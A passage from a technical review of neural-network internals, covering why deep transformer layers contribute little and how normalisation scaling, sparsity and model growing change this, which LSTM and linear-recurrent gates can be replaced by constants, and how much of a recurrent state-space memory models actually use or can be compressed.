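$$\left\|\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_1}\right\| \le \prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\left(1 + \frac{A}{\sigma_l} + \frac{B}{\sigma_l^2}\right),$$

with constants $A$ and $B$. If $\sigma_l^2$ grows exponentially, the factors approach 1 so quickly that the product levels off. For example, with $\sigma_l = e^{l/2}$, $A = 1$ and $B = 0$, all the layers after the tenth together raise the bound by only about 1%, however many there are. But this is the extreme case. Their analysis allows any growth of $\sigma_l^2$ between linear and exponential, and with linear growth the bound keeps rising with depth. It also assumes random, independent weights, which trained models do not have.

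A controlled experiment gives better evidence that normalisation matters. Sun and colleagues trained two models of 130 million weights that differed only in where they normalise. One used pre-layer normalisation, and the other normalised the stream after each addition, which keeps it from growing. In the pre-layer model, they could remove most layers after the first with negligible loss on a set of science questions. In the other model, the early layers were dispensable and the late ones critical. BERT-Large, an older model that also normalises after each addition, showed the same pattern.

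Returning to the older arrangement, which normalises after each addition, is impractical because it makes large models hard to train. Models of this kind with 250 million weights or more failed to learn, with perplexities above 1,300, compared with about 20 for pre-layer normalisation.

### Scaling the normalisation

The remedy that Sun and colleagues propose is to keep pre-layer normalisation but divide its output by the square root of the layer's number:

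$$\text{Norm}(h_l) \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}.$$

Deep layers then get smaller inputs and add less to the stream. In a 12-layer model, this kept the variance of the last layer's output at about 25, compared with 175 without the change. Perplexity fell from 26.73 to 25.76 at 130 million weights and from 17.02 to 15.71 at 1 billion. At 7 billion weights, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50. Removing a deep layer from the smallest model also did more damage than before.

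It isn't clear why this should make deep layers more useful. If a layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, layer 65 adds a vector of length 0.12 to a stream of length 2.2, or about 6%, compared with 12% in the earlier calculation. Scaling therefore makes the late layers' contributions even smaller relative to the stream at the start of training, so any benefit to them has to come from what they learn afterwards.

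In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) found no such benefit in a model with 1.7 billion weights. The model had a lower depth score with scaling than without, and its accuracy on a simple reasoning task peaked at an earlier layer. The loss was practically the same (1.97 and 1.96). The scaled model did about ten points better on a set of simple reasoning exercises but almost three points worse on math word problems.

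The amount of training may explain part of the disagreement about the loss. Kapl and colleagues trained this model on 400 billion tokens, while Sun and colleagues used about 9 billion for their 1-billion-weight model and 20 billion for their largest, so scaling may mainly speed up early learning. But in *LayerRoPE* (2026), Srivastava and Kanan found that scaling still helped after training on 107 billion tokens. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and a scaled model with 1.3 billion weights averaged 50.9% on seven tests, compared with 48.0% for the ordinary version.

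Srivastava and Kanan argue that the growth of the stream is not itself the problem. Normalisation includes a learned multiplier for each entry of the vector, and in 16 language models they found that these multipliers change systematically from layer to layer. They take this as a sign that models use the multipliers to mark depth. Their own method, LayerRoPE, makes the marking explicit. One set of multipliers serves all layers, and a simple rule rotates it and scales it by

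$$e^{\alpha}(l+1)^{\beta},$$

where training chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Dividing by the square root of the layer's number is close to the special case of $\beta = -\tfrac{1}{2}$. But LayerRoPE also scales what each block adds to the stream, with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Training reduced the blocks' inputs and increased their outputs, which made the variance of the stream 4 to 100 times larger than in the ordinary model.

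LayerRoPE matched the loss of the ordinary 1.3-billion-weight model with an estimated 3.4 times less training compute, which would be surprising if a large stream were enough to make deep layers useless. In narrow models of up to 512 layers, its loss fell almost steadily with depth, while ordinary models stopped improving after 256 layers and those with the square-root scaling got worse beyond 96. The usefulness of deep layers may therefore depend on how large the stream is relative to what each layer adds to it. Srivastava and Kanan mostly measured loss, though, and a falling loss does not show how the layers divide the work.

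### Sparser models and effective layers

Some common design choices also slow the growth of the stream. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, group them under "sparsity", used broadly to mean fewer or weaker connections. They count a layer as effective if replacing it with the linear map that best imitates it raises the loss by more than 10%. By this test, 12 of 12 layers were effective in their shallowest model, 13 of 16 in the next, then 15 of 24 and 18 of 32. Going from 12 to 32 layers therefore added only 6 effective layers. Layers that fail the test may still be used, because a linear map also responds to the input.

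The table shows what happened to models with about a billion active weights when Muhtar and colleagues changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Perplexity | Effective layers |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 0.1 instead of none | 15.63 → 14.83 | 75% → 81% |
| Training texts of 2,048 tokens instead of 256 | 18.51 → 14.51 | 69% → 81% |
| All heads in a layer share their keys and values | 14.52 → 14.47 | 81% → 87% |
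| 64 experts, of which 8 run, instead of one block of neurons | 14.52 → 13.82 | 81% → 94% |

In a model with 16 layers, the difference between 81% and 87% is one layer. The model with experts also had 7 billion weights in total, so its lower perplexity may have little to do with depth. Reducing the variance doesn't always help. With a weight decay of 1.0, the variance fell further, but the share of effective layers dropped to 69% and perplexity rose to 15.55.

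When Muhtar and colleagues doubled the number of layers from 16 to 32 and kept the model at 1.2 billion weights, accuracy on two tests fell by half a point and the share of effective layers fell from 75% to 53%. Together, longer texts, stronger weight decay, shared keys and values, and a mixture of experts brought the share back to 75% and raised accuracy by 4.6 points to 44.1%.

### Growing a model and looping it

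Another way to make late layers useful is to add layers during training. Kapl and colleagues trained a four-layer model, then inserted copies of four middle layers. They repeated these steps until the model had 24 layers. The copies start out identical and then develop separately. The finished model has the same architecture as an ordinary one, so any difference in how it uses its layers must come from training. Because the model is smaller early on, training was also 29% faster.

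The grown models used their late layers more. On a task that requires tracking the values of variables, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also harmed the grown models more.

Swapping whole blocks of four middle layers did fairly little damage to the grown models but quickly ruined the ordinary model. Reversing the order of layers within a block did hurt the grown models. Their blocks seem to perform similar computations, with each layer in a block playing a different role. A model can therefore tolerate having its blocks reordered even though it makes good use of its depth.

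This repetition resembles a looped model, in which the repeated blocks share their weights. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues compared the two kinds of model in *From Growing to Looping* (2026) and found that they use depth in much the same way. Both relied more on late layers than the ordinary model did, and their residual streams grew more slowly. In both, the contribution of attention rose and fell in a cycle of four layers. The table compares five models of the same width. "Facts" is a score for answering questions from memory, and the exercises include copying words and tracking variables.

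| Model | Layers with their own weights | Layers run | Facts | Maths word problems | Reasoning exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 24 | 18.6 | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Grown | 24 | 24 | 19.1 | 18.2% | 48.0% |
| Ordinary, shallow | 12 | 12 | 17.3 | 5.4% | 35.4% |
| All 12 layers looped twice | 12 | 24 | 15.3 | 3.3% | 41.2% |
| Middle 4 layers looped four times | 12 | 24 | 17.0 | 6.9% | 39.9% |

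The grown model did best in every column. After additional training on mathematical text, its lead over the ordinary model shrank to 1.3 points on word problems but was still about ten points on the reasoning exercises.

The looped models beat the ordinary 24-layer model on the reasoning exercises but were worse at facts and much worse at word problems. They have half as many layers with their own weights, so they can store less knowledge. Using the late layers more does not make a model better at everything. These results do not show how much each repeated pass adds.

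### Deeper models still score better

These results don't mean that developers could cut their models in half without hurting performance. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 base models from a public leaderboard and found that deeper ones generally scored higher, even after controlling for other factors related to size. In the table above, the ordinary 24-layer model solved more than twice as many word problems as the 12-layer one, although it also has more weights. Perplexity in the models of Muhtar and colleagues kept falling with depth, from 13.72 with 12 layers to 13.47 with 32, but again the deeper models had more weights. The averaging explanation predicts this combination of steady improvement and many similar layers.

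Some computations need several layers in sequence. Csordás and colleagues looked for them by removing one layer's output from the input of a single later layer at a time. Most pairs of layers in Llama 3.1 70B had little direct effect on each other, but a few had a strong one, including some that were far apart. Such links can reveal mechanisms like induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. An induction head depends on an earlier layer that has recorded, at each word, which word came before it.

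Liu and colleagues show how step-by-step computation can coexist with averaging. They gave Pythia-12B the sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle", and corrupted the vectors for "The Space Needle" so that the model failed. They then restored the original vector at one token and one layer at a time, and found two separate groups of layers where this recovered the answer. The earlier group retrieves what the model has stored about the Space Needle, and the later one picks out the city. Within each group, the recovery varied from layer to layer, which suggests that several layers perform the same function. Adding layers to such a model might enlarge the groups without adding a third step, so the number of layers is only an upper limit on the number of sequential steps.

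## Gates that could be replaced by constants

Gates set how much of its input each layer of a highway network copies to the next layer, and how much of its memory a recurrent network copies from each step to the next. A gate can be important even if its multiplier barely changes with the input. If the multiplier is always close to 0.9, for example, the network needs the multiplication but not the weights that compute a new multiplier at every step.

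### What each gate of an LSTM does

At every step, an LSTM computes three gates and some proposed new content from the current input $e_t$ and its own previous output $h_{t-1}$:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f e_t + R_f h_{t-1} + b_f), \qquad i_t = \sigma(W_i e_t + R_i h_{t-1} + b_i),$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o e_t + R_o h_{t-1} + b_o), \qquad \tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c e_t + R_c h_{t-1} + b_c).$$

It then updates two vectors, the cell state $c_t$ and the hidden state $h_t$:

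$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

The forget gate scales the old cell state, and the input gate scales the new content. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the result the rest of the network receives. Suppose one entry of the cell state is 2, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the new content is 0.4. The entry stays at $0.9 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 2$. With an output gate of 0.1, the hidden state is only $0.1 \times \tanh(2) \approx 0.1$, so the cell keeps its value but currently has little effect on the rest of the network.

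The original design had no forget gate, as Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2016) recount in *LSTM*. A later paper added one so that the network could reset its memory.

An LSTM can carry information forward in two ways. The cell state passes from one step to the next with only a multiplication and an addition. The hidden state passes through the matrices $R$ and affects the new content and all three gates. A trained network may rely on either or both.

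### The forget gate in a Sokoban network

The forget gate in Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban network does very little selecting. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The network has three LSTM layers and runs them all three times before each move, with each run called a tick. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the grid. The output gate uses $\tanh$ instead of $\sigma$, so it can be negative and reverse the sign of what it multiplies.

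Taufeeque and colleagues replaced one quantity at a time with its mean, in all three layers, at the first tick of every move, when information from earlier moves comes in. Fixing the forget gate lowered performance by 2.66%, and fixing the cell state lowered it by 21.28%. With any one of the input gate, the output gate, the proposed content or the hidden state fixed, the network solved no levels.

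The forget gate and the old cell state enter the equations only as the product $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$. If both are averages, this product is a constant $\mu$, and the two updates shrink to

$$c_t \approx \mu + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t \approx o_t \odot \tanh(\mu + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t).$$

For example, with an average forget gate of 0.5 and an average cell state of 0.2, $\mu$ is 0.1. An input gate of 0.9 and new content of 0.8 then give a cell state of 0.82, regardless of the previous cell state. The hidden state is 0.61 if the output gate is 0.9, or −0.61 if the output gate is −0.9.

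The simplification is rough, since a loss of 21% means that the old cell state helps with many levels. Holding both quantities constant might also reduce performance more than holding either one constant. The forget gate was still free to vary at the second and third ticks.

Taufeeque and colleagues found one place where the forget gate is important. Four channels, one for each direction, pick out the player's next move from the longer plan, and the forget gate helps build up the signal for the chosen direction. The signal becomes strong at the second tick, so an ablation at the first tick may have missed part of what the gate does in these channels.

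### Why this network still depends on recurrence

Without the old cell state, the equations still use information from earlier steps, because $h_{t-1}$ feeds both gates and the new content. $h_{t-1}$ also carries the network's plans. A high value in a "down" channel at a square means that the player will push a box down from there. The weights between channels extend the planned paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

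Clearing the previous values of the 59 channels that hold such paths caused the 57.6% drop in the solve rate described earlier. That drop is a better estimate of how much the plans matter than the total failure after averaging the hidden state, because the average may also have fed false information to the gates.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) provides more evidence. Showing the network the first board for six extra steps before letting it move raised its success rate by 4.7%. The board did not change during those steps, so the gain had to come from what the network carried from step to step.

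How the plans work also explains why constants cannot replace the input and output gates. Suppose one box must go right from a square and another must later go down from the same square. A long-term channel stores the later move. While the first move is pending, the "right" channel lowers the input gate of the short-term "down" channel, which keeps that channel inactive. Once the first box has moved, the input gate opens and the later move enters the short-term plan.

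The output gate has a different role at walls, where it becomes strongly negative. The negative value spreads back along the path and weakens it, which lets another path take over. When the researchers forced the values near one wall to be positive, the network kept a plan that ran straight through the wall.

By contrast, the cell state looked very similar to the hidden state. It may hold much the same information, which would make it redundant rather than empty.

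Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights. All four developed channels for paths, weights that extend the paths, and weights that make competing paths suppress each other, so this way of storing plans seems to be a stable outcome of training. But the gate ablations and the memory-clearing experiment cover only the original network, so the 2.66% could be particular to that network.

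### Training LSTMs with parts missing

Greff and colleagues asked whether an LSTM needs each of its gates. They trained versions that each lacked or changed one part, on three tasks: recognising speech sounds, reading handwriting and predicting the next notes in Bach chorales. For every version and task, they tried 200 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate and the number of units, for a total of 5,400 training runs. The table compares the best tenth of runs for some versions with the best tenth for the standard LSTM.

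| Change | Speech | Handwriting | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gate fixed at 1 | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| No $\tanh$ on the cell state | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Input gate fixed at 1 | Worse | Worse | No significant change |
| Output gate fixed at 1 | Worse | Worse | No significant change |
| Forget gate set to 1 minus the input gate | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

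The last row shows that an LSTM does not need separate weights for the forget and input gates, since one gate can determine the other.

The first row does not necessarily contradict the Sokoban result, because a forget gate fixed at 1 never forgets anything. The speech recordings average 304 time steps. If every step adds 0.1 to an entry of the cell state, the entry reaches about 30 by the end, where $\tanh$ is flat and further input makes no difference. With a forget gate fixed at 0.9, the same entry would level off at $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$. Greff and colleagues did not try such a constant, so their result shows that these networks need to forget, but not whether the rate of forgetting has to depend on the input.

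Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, removed a different part. An LSTM contains a simple recurrent network, namely the formula for $\tilde{c}_t$, which mixes the previous hidden state into the new content. They replaced it with $\tilde{c}_t = W_c e_t$, which depends only on the current word. Context then enters the cell state only through the gates, as a weighted sum:

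$$c_t = \sum_{j \le t} \Big( i_j \odot \prod_{k=j+1}^{t} f_k \Big) \odot \tilde{c}_j.$$

A word that enters with an input gate of 0.8 and then passes through forget gates of 0.9 and 0.5 has a weight of $0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.36$ two steps later.

The table shows results for one model on each of four language tasks. Lower is better for perplexity, and higher is better for the rest.

| Model | Next word (perplexity) | Answering questions (F1) | Parsing sentences (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
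|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LSTM | 78.8 | 78.2 | 88.05 | 38.19 |
| No inner recurrent network | 76.0 | 77.2 | 88.49 | 37.84 |
| Also no output gate | 78.5 | 77.9 | 88.31 | 38.36 |
| No inner recurrent network, gates depend on the current word only | 82.9 | 77.2 | 87.96 | 36.98 |
| Inner recurrent network alone | 126.1 | 66.5 | 84.61 | 26.52 |

Removing the inner recurrent network made little difference and sometimes helped, even though Levy and colleagues used settings tuned for the full LSTM. Keeping only the inner network gave much worse results. But that version lacks the cell state as well as the gates, so its poor scores do not show how much the gates' variation matters. The gates in the other versions still respond to the current word, so none of the five models replaces them with constants.

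These language models and the Sokoban network share an architecture but carry information in opposite ways. The language models did well when the cell state was their main memory and the new content did not depend on the hidden state. The Sokoban network relies on its hidden state and loses only about a fifth of its performance without the old cell state. This is probably because extending a path requires computing each new square from the squares already planned, which a weighted sum of separate observations cannot do. Taufeeque and colleagues ablated a trained network without retraining it, so a Sokoban network trained without the inner recurrence might still find another way to plan.

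### Saturation

A gate may also stay nearly constant because it is hard to train. If $g = \sigma(z)$, then

$$\frac{dg}{dz} = g(1-g).$$

This slope is 0.25 at $g = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $g = 0.99$. Raising $z$ by 0.1 therefore moves a gate at 0.5 by about 0.025, but a gate at 0.99 by only about 0.001. A gate near 0 or 1 is saturated, so gradient descent can barely change it.

Long memory requires forget gates close to 1, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. With a constant forget gate $f$, a stored value lasts for roughly $1/(1-f)$ steps. Gu, Gulcehre and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* that gates usually start near 0.5, which gives about two steps. A common trick is to start with a bias of 1, but $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, which gives only 3.7 steps. To hold a value for 500 steps, the gate has to reach 0.998, where the sigmoid's slope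 is 0.002.

Saturation probably makes it harder for a gate to learn to respond to particular inputs than to learn a constant. The bias $b_f$ affects the gate at every step, so its small gradients can add up over hundreds of steps. Weights that should change the gate for just one rare word get a useful gradient only when that word occurs.

Gu and colleagues compared several remedies. Chrono initialisation, an earlier method, starts the biases at large values to give the gates long timescales. Their own uniform initialisation spreads the starting values of the gates evenly between 0 and 1, so that some units forget quickly and others slowly. They also add a refine gate $r$, which adjusts the forget gate:

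$$g = r\,\big(1 - (1-f)^2\big) + (1-r)\,f^2.$$

With $f = 0.9$, the combined gate $g$ ranges from 0.81 to 0.99, depending on $r$. At the top of this range, the slope with respect to the forget gate's input is $2(1-f) \times f(1-f) = 0.018$, almost twice the slope of an ordinary gate at 0.99.

In the task used to test these methods, the network reads ten digits, waits through hundreds of blank steps and then repeats the digits. The standard LSTM made no progress because its forget gates never got close enough to 1. With chrono initialisation, the network solved the task, but its gates started at extreme values and barely changed during training. A network can thus succeed at a long-memory task with gate values determined almost entirely by the initial biases its designers chose. With both uniform initialisation and the refine gate, the network also solved the task, but it learned the extreme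 values during training.

The benefit was smaller for ordinary text, where the relevant words are usually closer together. On Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from 35.8 for the standard LSTM to 34.9 with uniform initialisation and 34.6 with the refine gate added. Chrono initialisation raised it to 36.4. The survey *Speed Always Wins* (2025) describes a newer design, ReGLA, that applies the idea of the refine gate to saturated forget gates in linear attention.

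Saturation is not always a problem, and a saturated gate is not necessarily constant. In *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training*, Li, He and colleagues (2018) found that most input and forget gate values in a trained translation model were around 0.5. They then trained models with random noise in these gates, which pushed the values towards 0 or 1. On a standard set of news text, perplexity improved from 57.3 to 56.1.

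Li and colleagues describe the resulting gates as insensitive to their inputs, and could compress the gates' weights without loss. But the gates are insensitive only to small changes. A gate that is 0 inside a phrase and 1 at its end still depends strongly on the text, and some of their gates did mark boundaries within sentences. A histogram centred on 0.5 does not show that any gate is constant either, because small variations around 0.5 could carry information. Performance fell when Li and colleagues also pushed the output gates towards 0 or 1, which suggests that the intermediate values of those gates are useful.

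### When gates learn to depend on the input

Whether a gate learns to select inputs depends partly on the training data. Fan (2026), in *The Homunculus in Deep Learning*, trained recurrent networks to classify sequences in which the informative input came long before the answer. When every training example had a long gap, networks with and without gates both failed. When some examples had short gaps, the gated networks learned from those which inputs to store, then did the same over long gaps. In the successful runs, larger gradients reached the early steps, and state updates depended more clearly on the input.

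Short gaps help because more of a stored value survives them. With forget gates near 0.5, about 3% of the value remains after five steps. After 100 steps, less than one part in $10^{30}$ remains, which leaves almost nothing for training to work with. Fan's tasks were artificial, and ordinary text contains both short and long gaps, so large language models may never face this problem in such a pure form.

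The task also has to reward selection. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) makes the comparison missing from the LSTM studies by training networks with learned constants in place of input-dependent gates. These networks failed to achieve meaningful performance on tasks that required recalling items, copying only certain tokens or combining permutations, even when they were made larger in the ways the paper tried. Results on a compression task were more mixed. This fits the view that a network with a fixed rate of forgetting cannot store some tokens and ignore others, but may do well enough when all tokens should be treated similarly.

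Some tasks need a gate that responds to more than the current token. *Where Should a Gate Look?* (2026) tested small networks on finding an earlier occurrence of a token and repeating what came after it. Networks whose gates depended only on the current input consistently failed, while those whose gates depended on the memory did well. In this task, the same token may need a different gate value each time, depending on what came before. In copying tasks with blanks to skip, by contrast, the token alone determines whether it should be stored.

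Using a set of artificial tasks, Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* that gates and rapid forgetting helped networks recall relevant inputs. Mixing the channels of the state was unnecessary for picking out those inputs but critical for generalisation. So Levy and colleagues' success without the inner recurrent network may not extend to tasks that differ more from the training data.

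### Gates in current language models

Some recent designs use a constant forget gate on purpose. In RetNet, according to *Speed Always Wins*, the memory decays at a rate that does not depend on the data. Many later designs compute the rate from the input. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) gives the rule for one of them, Mamba-2, as

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top.$$

The memory $S_t$ is a matrix, and $\alpha_t$ is a single number between 0 and 1 for each head. The last term adds the new key and value.

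In the gated attention models of Qiu and colleagues, described earlier, a gate that was the same for every input gave about 40% of the best gate's improvement in perplexity.

*SDG* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether recurrent language models benefit from gates that also depend on the memory. The models have 1.3 billion weights and keep their ordinary gates, which are computed from the tokens. After every 64 tokens, an additional gate scales each memory entry separately, based on how the memory has changed. These gates all start at 0.9999. If they stayed there, they would remove less than 1% of the memory over 4,096 tokens, so any real benefit must come from entries whose gates move away from that value. The added gates improved perplexity and average retrieval from real texts in all four designs tested, but results on reasoning and other long-text tasks were mixed.

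The forget gates in Qwen3.5 combine a constant with an input-dependent part. Mia and Amini (2026), in *Forget Faster, Think Shorter*, write the gate of head $h$ as

$$\alpha_{t,h} = \exp(-\lambda_h \delta_{t,h}).$$

The rate $\lambda_h$ is fixed after training, while the step $\delta_{t,h}$ depends on the input. Every rate was multiplied by the same factor, without retraining. Doubling the rates squares every gate, so a gate of 0.99 becomes 0.98, and a stored value loses half its size in about 34 tokens instead of 69.

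Doubling the forgetting rates made models of 2, 4 and 9 billion weights write 12% to 23% less reasoning on a set of mathematics problems, with no detected loss of accuracy. Halving the rates made them write 32% to 55% more, and the smallest model's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 25.0%, largely because many answers ran past the length limit. The rate of forgetting therefore matters, but the models tolerate some change in it. The experiment changed only the constant part of the gates, so it does not show how much the models rely on the input-dependent part. Fixing $\delta_{t,h}$ at its mean for each head, over longer and longer stretches of text, would test that.

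The gates in a transformer's neurons can have an effect even when closed, because functions such as SiLU then give small negative values instead of zero. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) studied this effect in ten language models. Summed over many neurons, these values partly cancel what the previous layer wrote to the residual stream.

Setting the closed gates in a single block of neurons to exactly zero almost eliminated this cancellation. On a scale where −1 means two layers write in opposite directions and 0 means their directions are unrelated, the value rose from −0.18 to −0.03 in one case and from −0.22 to +0.03 in another. Much of the cancellation did not depend on what the previous layer wrote, since the next layer also damped random vectors substituted for the previous layer's output. So the closed gates in these models have a measurable effect together, even though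 each one passes on very little.

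## Recurrent memory that stays nearly empty or is bypassed

Gates determine how long a recurrent network keeps what it has stored, but not how much of its memory it fills. In many recent language models this memory is a large matrix, and researchers have removed at least half of it with little effect on next-word prediction. In some models that also have attention, the memory contributed almost nothing.

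### Storing the past in a matrix

An ordinary attention head keeps the key and value of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. Linear attention adds them all into one matrix of fixed size, the state. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, write the simplest version as

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t.$$

The product $v_t k_t^\top$ is a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is entry $i$ of the value times entry $j$ of the key. After two tokens, a query $q$ gives

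$$S_2 q = v_1 (k_1 \cdot q) + v_2 (k_2 \cdot q),$$

so each value comes back in proportion to how well its key matches the query. If the keys have length 1 and are perpendicular, the query $q = k_1$ returns exactly $v_1$. If instead $k_1 \cdot k_2 = 0.5$, the same query returns $v_1 + 0.5\,v_2$, a mixture. A space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 mutually perpendicular directions, so a state with keys of that length can keep at most 128 pairs fully separate.

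State-space models such as Mamba-2 follow nearly the same rule, with a forget gate on the old state. DeltaNet, another variant, first erases some of what the state holds under the current key:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top.$$

With $\beta_t = 1$ and a key of length 1, the new value completely replaces the old one.

Each token adds at most one independent direction to the state, so it raises the state's rank by at most one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* that a $d \times d$ state that starts empty has rank at most $\min(t, d)$ after $t$ tokens. A $128 \times 128$ state therefore needs at least 128 tokens to reach full rank.

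### Effective rank and rank utilisation

The exact rank is a poor measure of use, because a little numerical noise gives almost any matrix full rank. Nazari and Rusch use the matrix's singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how strongly it responds along each of its independent directions. They define effective rank and rank utilisation as

$$\text{er}(S) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}, \qquad u(S) = \frac{\text{er}(S)}{d}.$$

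The effective rank is 1 if a single direction has all the strength and $d$ if all directions are equally strong.

Suppose a four-dimensional state holds four perpendicular values of lengths 10, 2, 1 and 1, each under its own key, and the keys are also perpendicular. The singular values are then the four lengths, so the effective rank is $(100 + 4 + 1 + 1)/100 = 1.06$ and the utilisation is $1.06/4 \approx 0.27$, barely above the minimum of 0.25. The memory is almost empty by this measure, but a query that exactly matches the third key still returns the third value.

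Small errors in a query can become large errors in the output. If the query for the third value also contains 0.1 of the first key, the output includes $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ unit of the first value, as much as of the third value itself. A 10% error in the query has become a 100% error in the output. Nazari and Rusch prove that the worst such amplification is at least $1/\sqrt{u(S)}$. So low utilisation means that some of the memory is hard to read reliably, not that this part is empty.

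Other researchers count directions differently, and their methods give quite different results for the same state. *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (Shang, Cao and Han, 2026) uses the formula $(\sum \sigma_i^2)^2 / \sum \sigma_i^4$, which gives 1.12. *SPARE* (Wan, Zheng and Chen, 2026) counts the directions needed to keep 95% of the sum of squares, which gives 2. Sun and colleagues count every direction more than one ten-thousandth as strong as the strongest, which gives 4, so this memory is full by their measure.

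### Effective state-size

All these measures describe the state at one moment and leave out whether later outputs depend on it. Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, start from a layer's inputs and outputs instead. Many kinds of layer, including attention and linear attention, compute each output as a weighted sum of the inputs so far:

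$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} T_{ij}\, u_j.$$

The effective state-size at position $i$ is the rank of $H_i$, the block of the matrix $T$ that links all inputs before $i$ to all outputs from $i$ onwards. If $T$ is the same for every input, this rank is the smallest memory size with which any recurrence could produce those outputs.

For example, a layer might have two memory cells, one that adds up the inputs and one that alternately adds and subtracts them. After the inputs 3, 1 and 4, the cells hold 8 and 6. If the output reads only the first cell, every earlier input has a weight of 1 in every later output, so $H_i$ consists entirely of ones and has rank 1. The layer has a capacity of 2 but an effective state-size of 1, even though both cells store information about past inputs.

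In practice, researchers again have to decide which singular values of $H_i$ are large enough to count. They can set a tolerance, or avoid that choice by computing

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_m p_m \ln p_m\Big),$$

where $p_m$ is the share of singular value $m$ in their sum. The result is 1 for a single direction and $n$ for $n$ equal ones.

In attention and gated recurrence, $T$ depends on the input. A recurrence of the minimal size might then need future tokens to set its weights, so the effective state-size is only a lower bound on the memory required. The effective state-size still correlated with accuracy when Parnichkun and colleagues trained small models with four kinds of attention to recall values from a list of key–value pairs. Capacity alone can mislead because models with equal capacity may learn to use different amounts of it.

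### How much of the state researchers can remove

Mamba-2 states have an effective rank close to the minimum of 1. Shang and colleagues recorded the states of five models with 130 million to 2.7 billion weights on four passages from Wikipedia. The median effective rank was between 1.16 and 1.33, and about nine in ten heads had an effective rank of 2 or less. The dominant direction was usually close to the average of what the layer writes. Most of these states are therefore roughly a running mean of the text, which does not preserve which value belonged to which key.

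But the strength of the outputs was spread over about ten times as many directions, so the weak directions matter more than their size suggests. To compress the state, Shang and colleagues keep the directions that the model both writes to and reads from strongly. Halving the state this way raised perplexity by 0.3 on average, and keeping a quarter raised it by 1.3. An earlier method, which keeps or drops the state's original coordinates one by one, raised perplexity by 1.6 at half size. The useful content is therefore concentrated in some directions that combine many coordinates.

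Some of the damage doesn't show up in perplexity. With half the state, the models' accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 8.8 percentage points. When the models had to repeat a five-digit number from a text of 512 tokens, average accuracy fell only from 84% to 81% at half size. At quarter size, it fell to 5% if every layer kept the same share of its state, but to 65% if layers with more even singular values kept a larger share.

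Recalling the number depends mostly on a few layers. In the smallest model, shrinking the state to 8 dimensions in layer 4 alone reduced recall by 67 points. The same change reduced recall by 45 points in layer 14, 34 points in layer 10, and at most 5 points in any other layer. Shang and colleagues also compared ways of dividing a fixed budget between these layers and the rest. Two divisions that differed by 2% in perplexity differed sixfold in recall. An average over layers would make this memory look nearly empty and hide the few layers that need most of their state.

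Nazari and Rusch removed half the key dimensions from Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet with a forget gate, and briefly retrained it. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 16.8 to 16.3. A smaller memory should not help, so the extra training probably explains the improvement. Choosing the dimensions at random worked almost as well, giving 16.9. In a Mamba-2 model with 7 billion weights and no retraining, perplexity rose from 14.5 to 16.7 with the best choice of dimensions and to 25.7 with the worst.

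The drawback is clearer in tests that require finding something in a text. The table includes three hybrid models (Qwen3.5, OLMo Hybrid and Granite), which combine recurrent layers with ordinary attention layers.

| Model | State removed | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, average of five sizes | Half | Number in 512 tokens | 83.9% | 81.1% |
| Mamba-2, average of five sizes | Three quarters | Number in 512 tokens | 83.9% | 64.6% |
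| Gated DeltaNet 1.3B | Half | Fact in 4,000 tokens | 81.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Half | Fact in 4,000 tokens | 100% | 100% |
| OLMo Hybrid 7B | Three quarters | Six tests of retrieval and question answering | 60.1% | 61.6% |
| Granite 4.0 H-Small | Three quarters | The same six tests | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| OLMo Hybrid 7B | Three quarters | One of several facts in 32,000 tokens | 97.9% | 85.4% |

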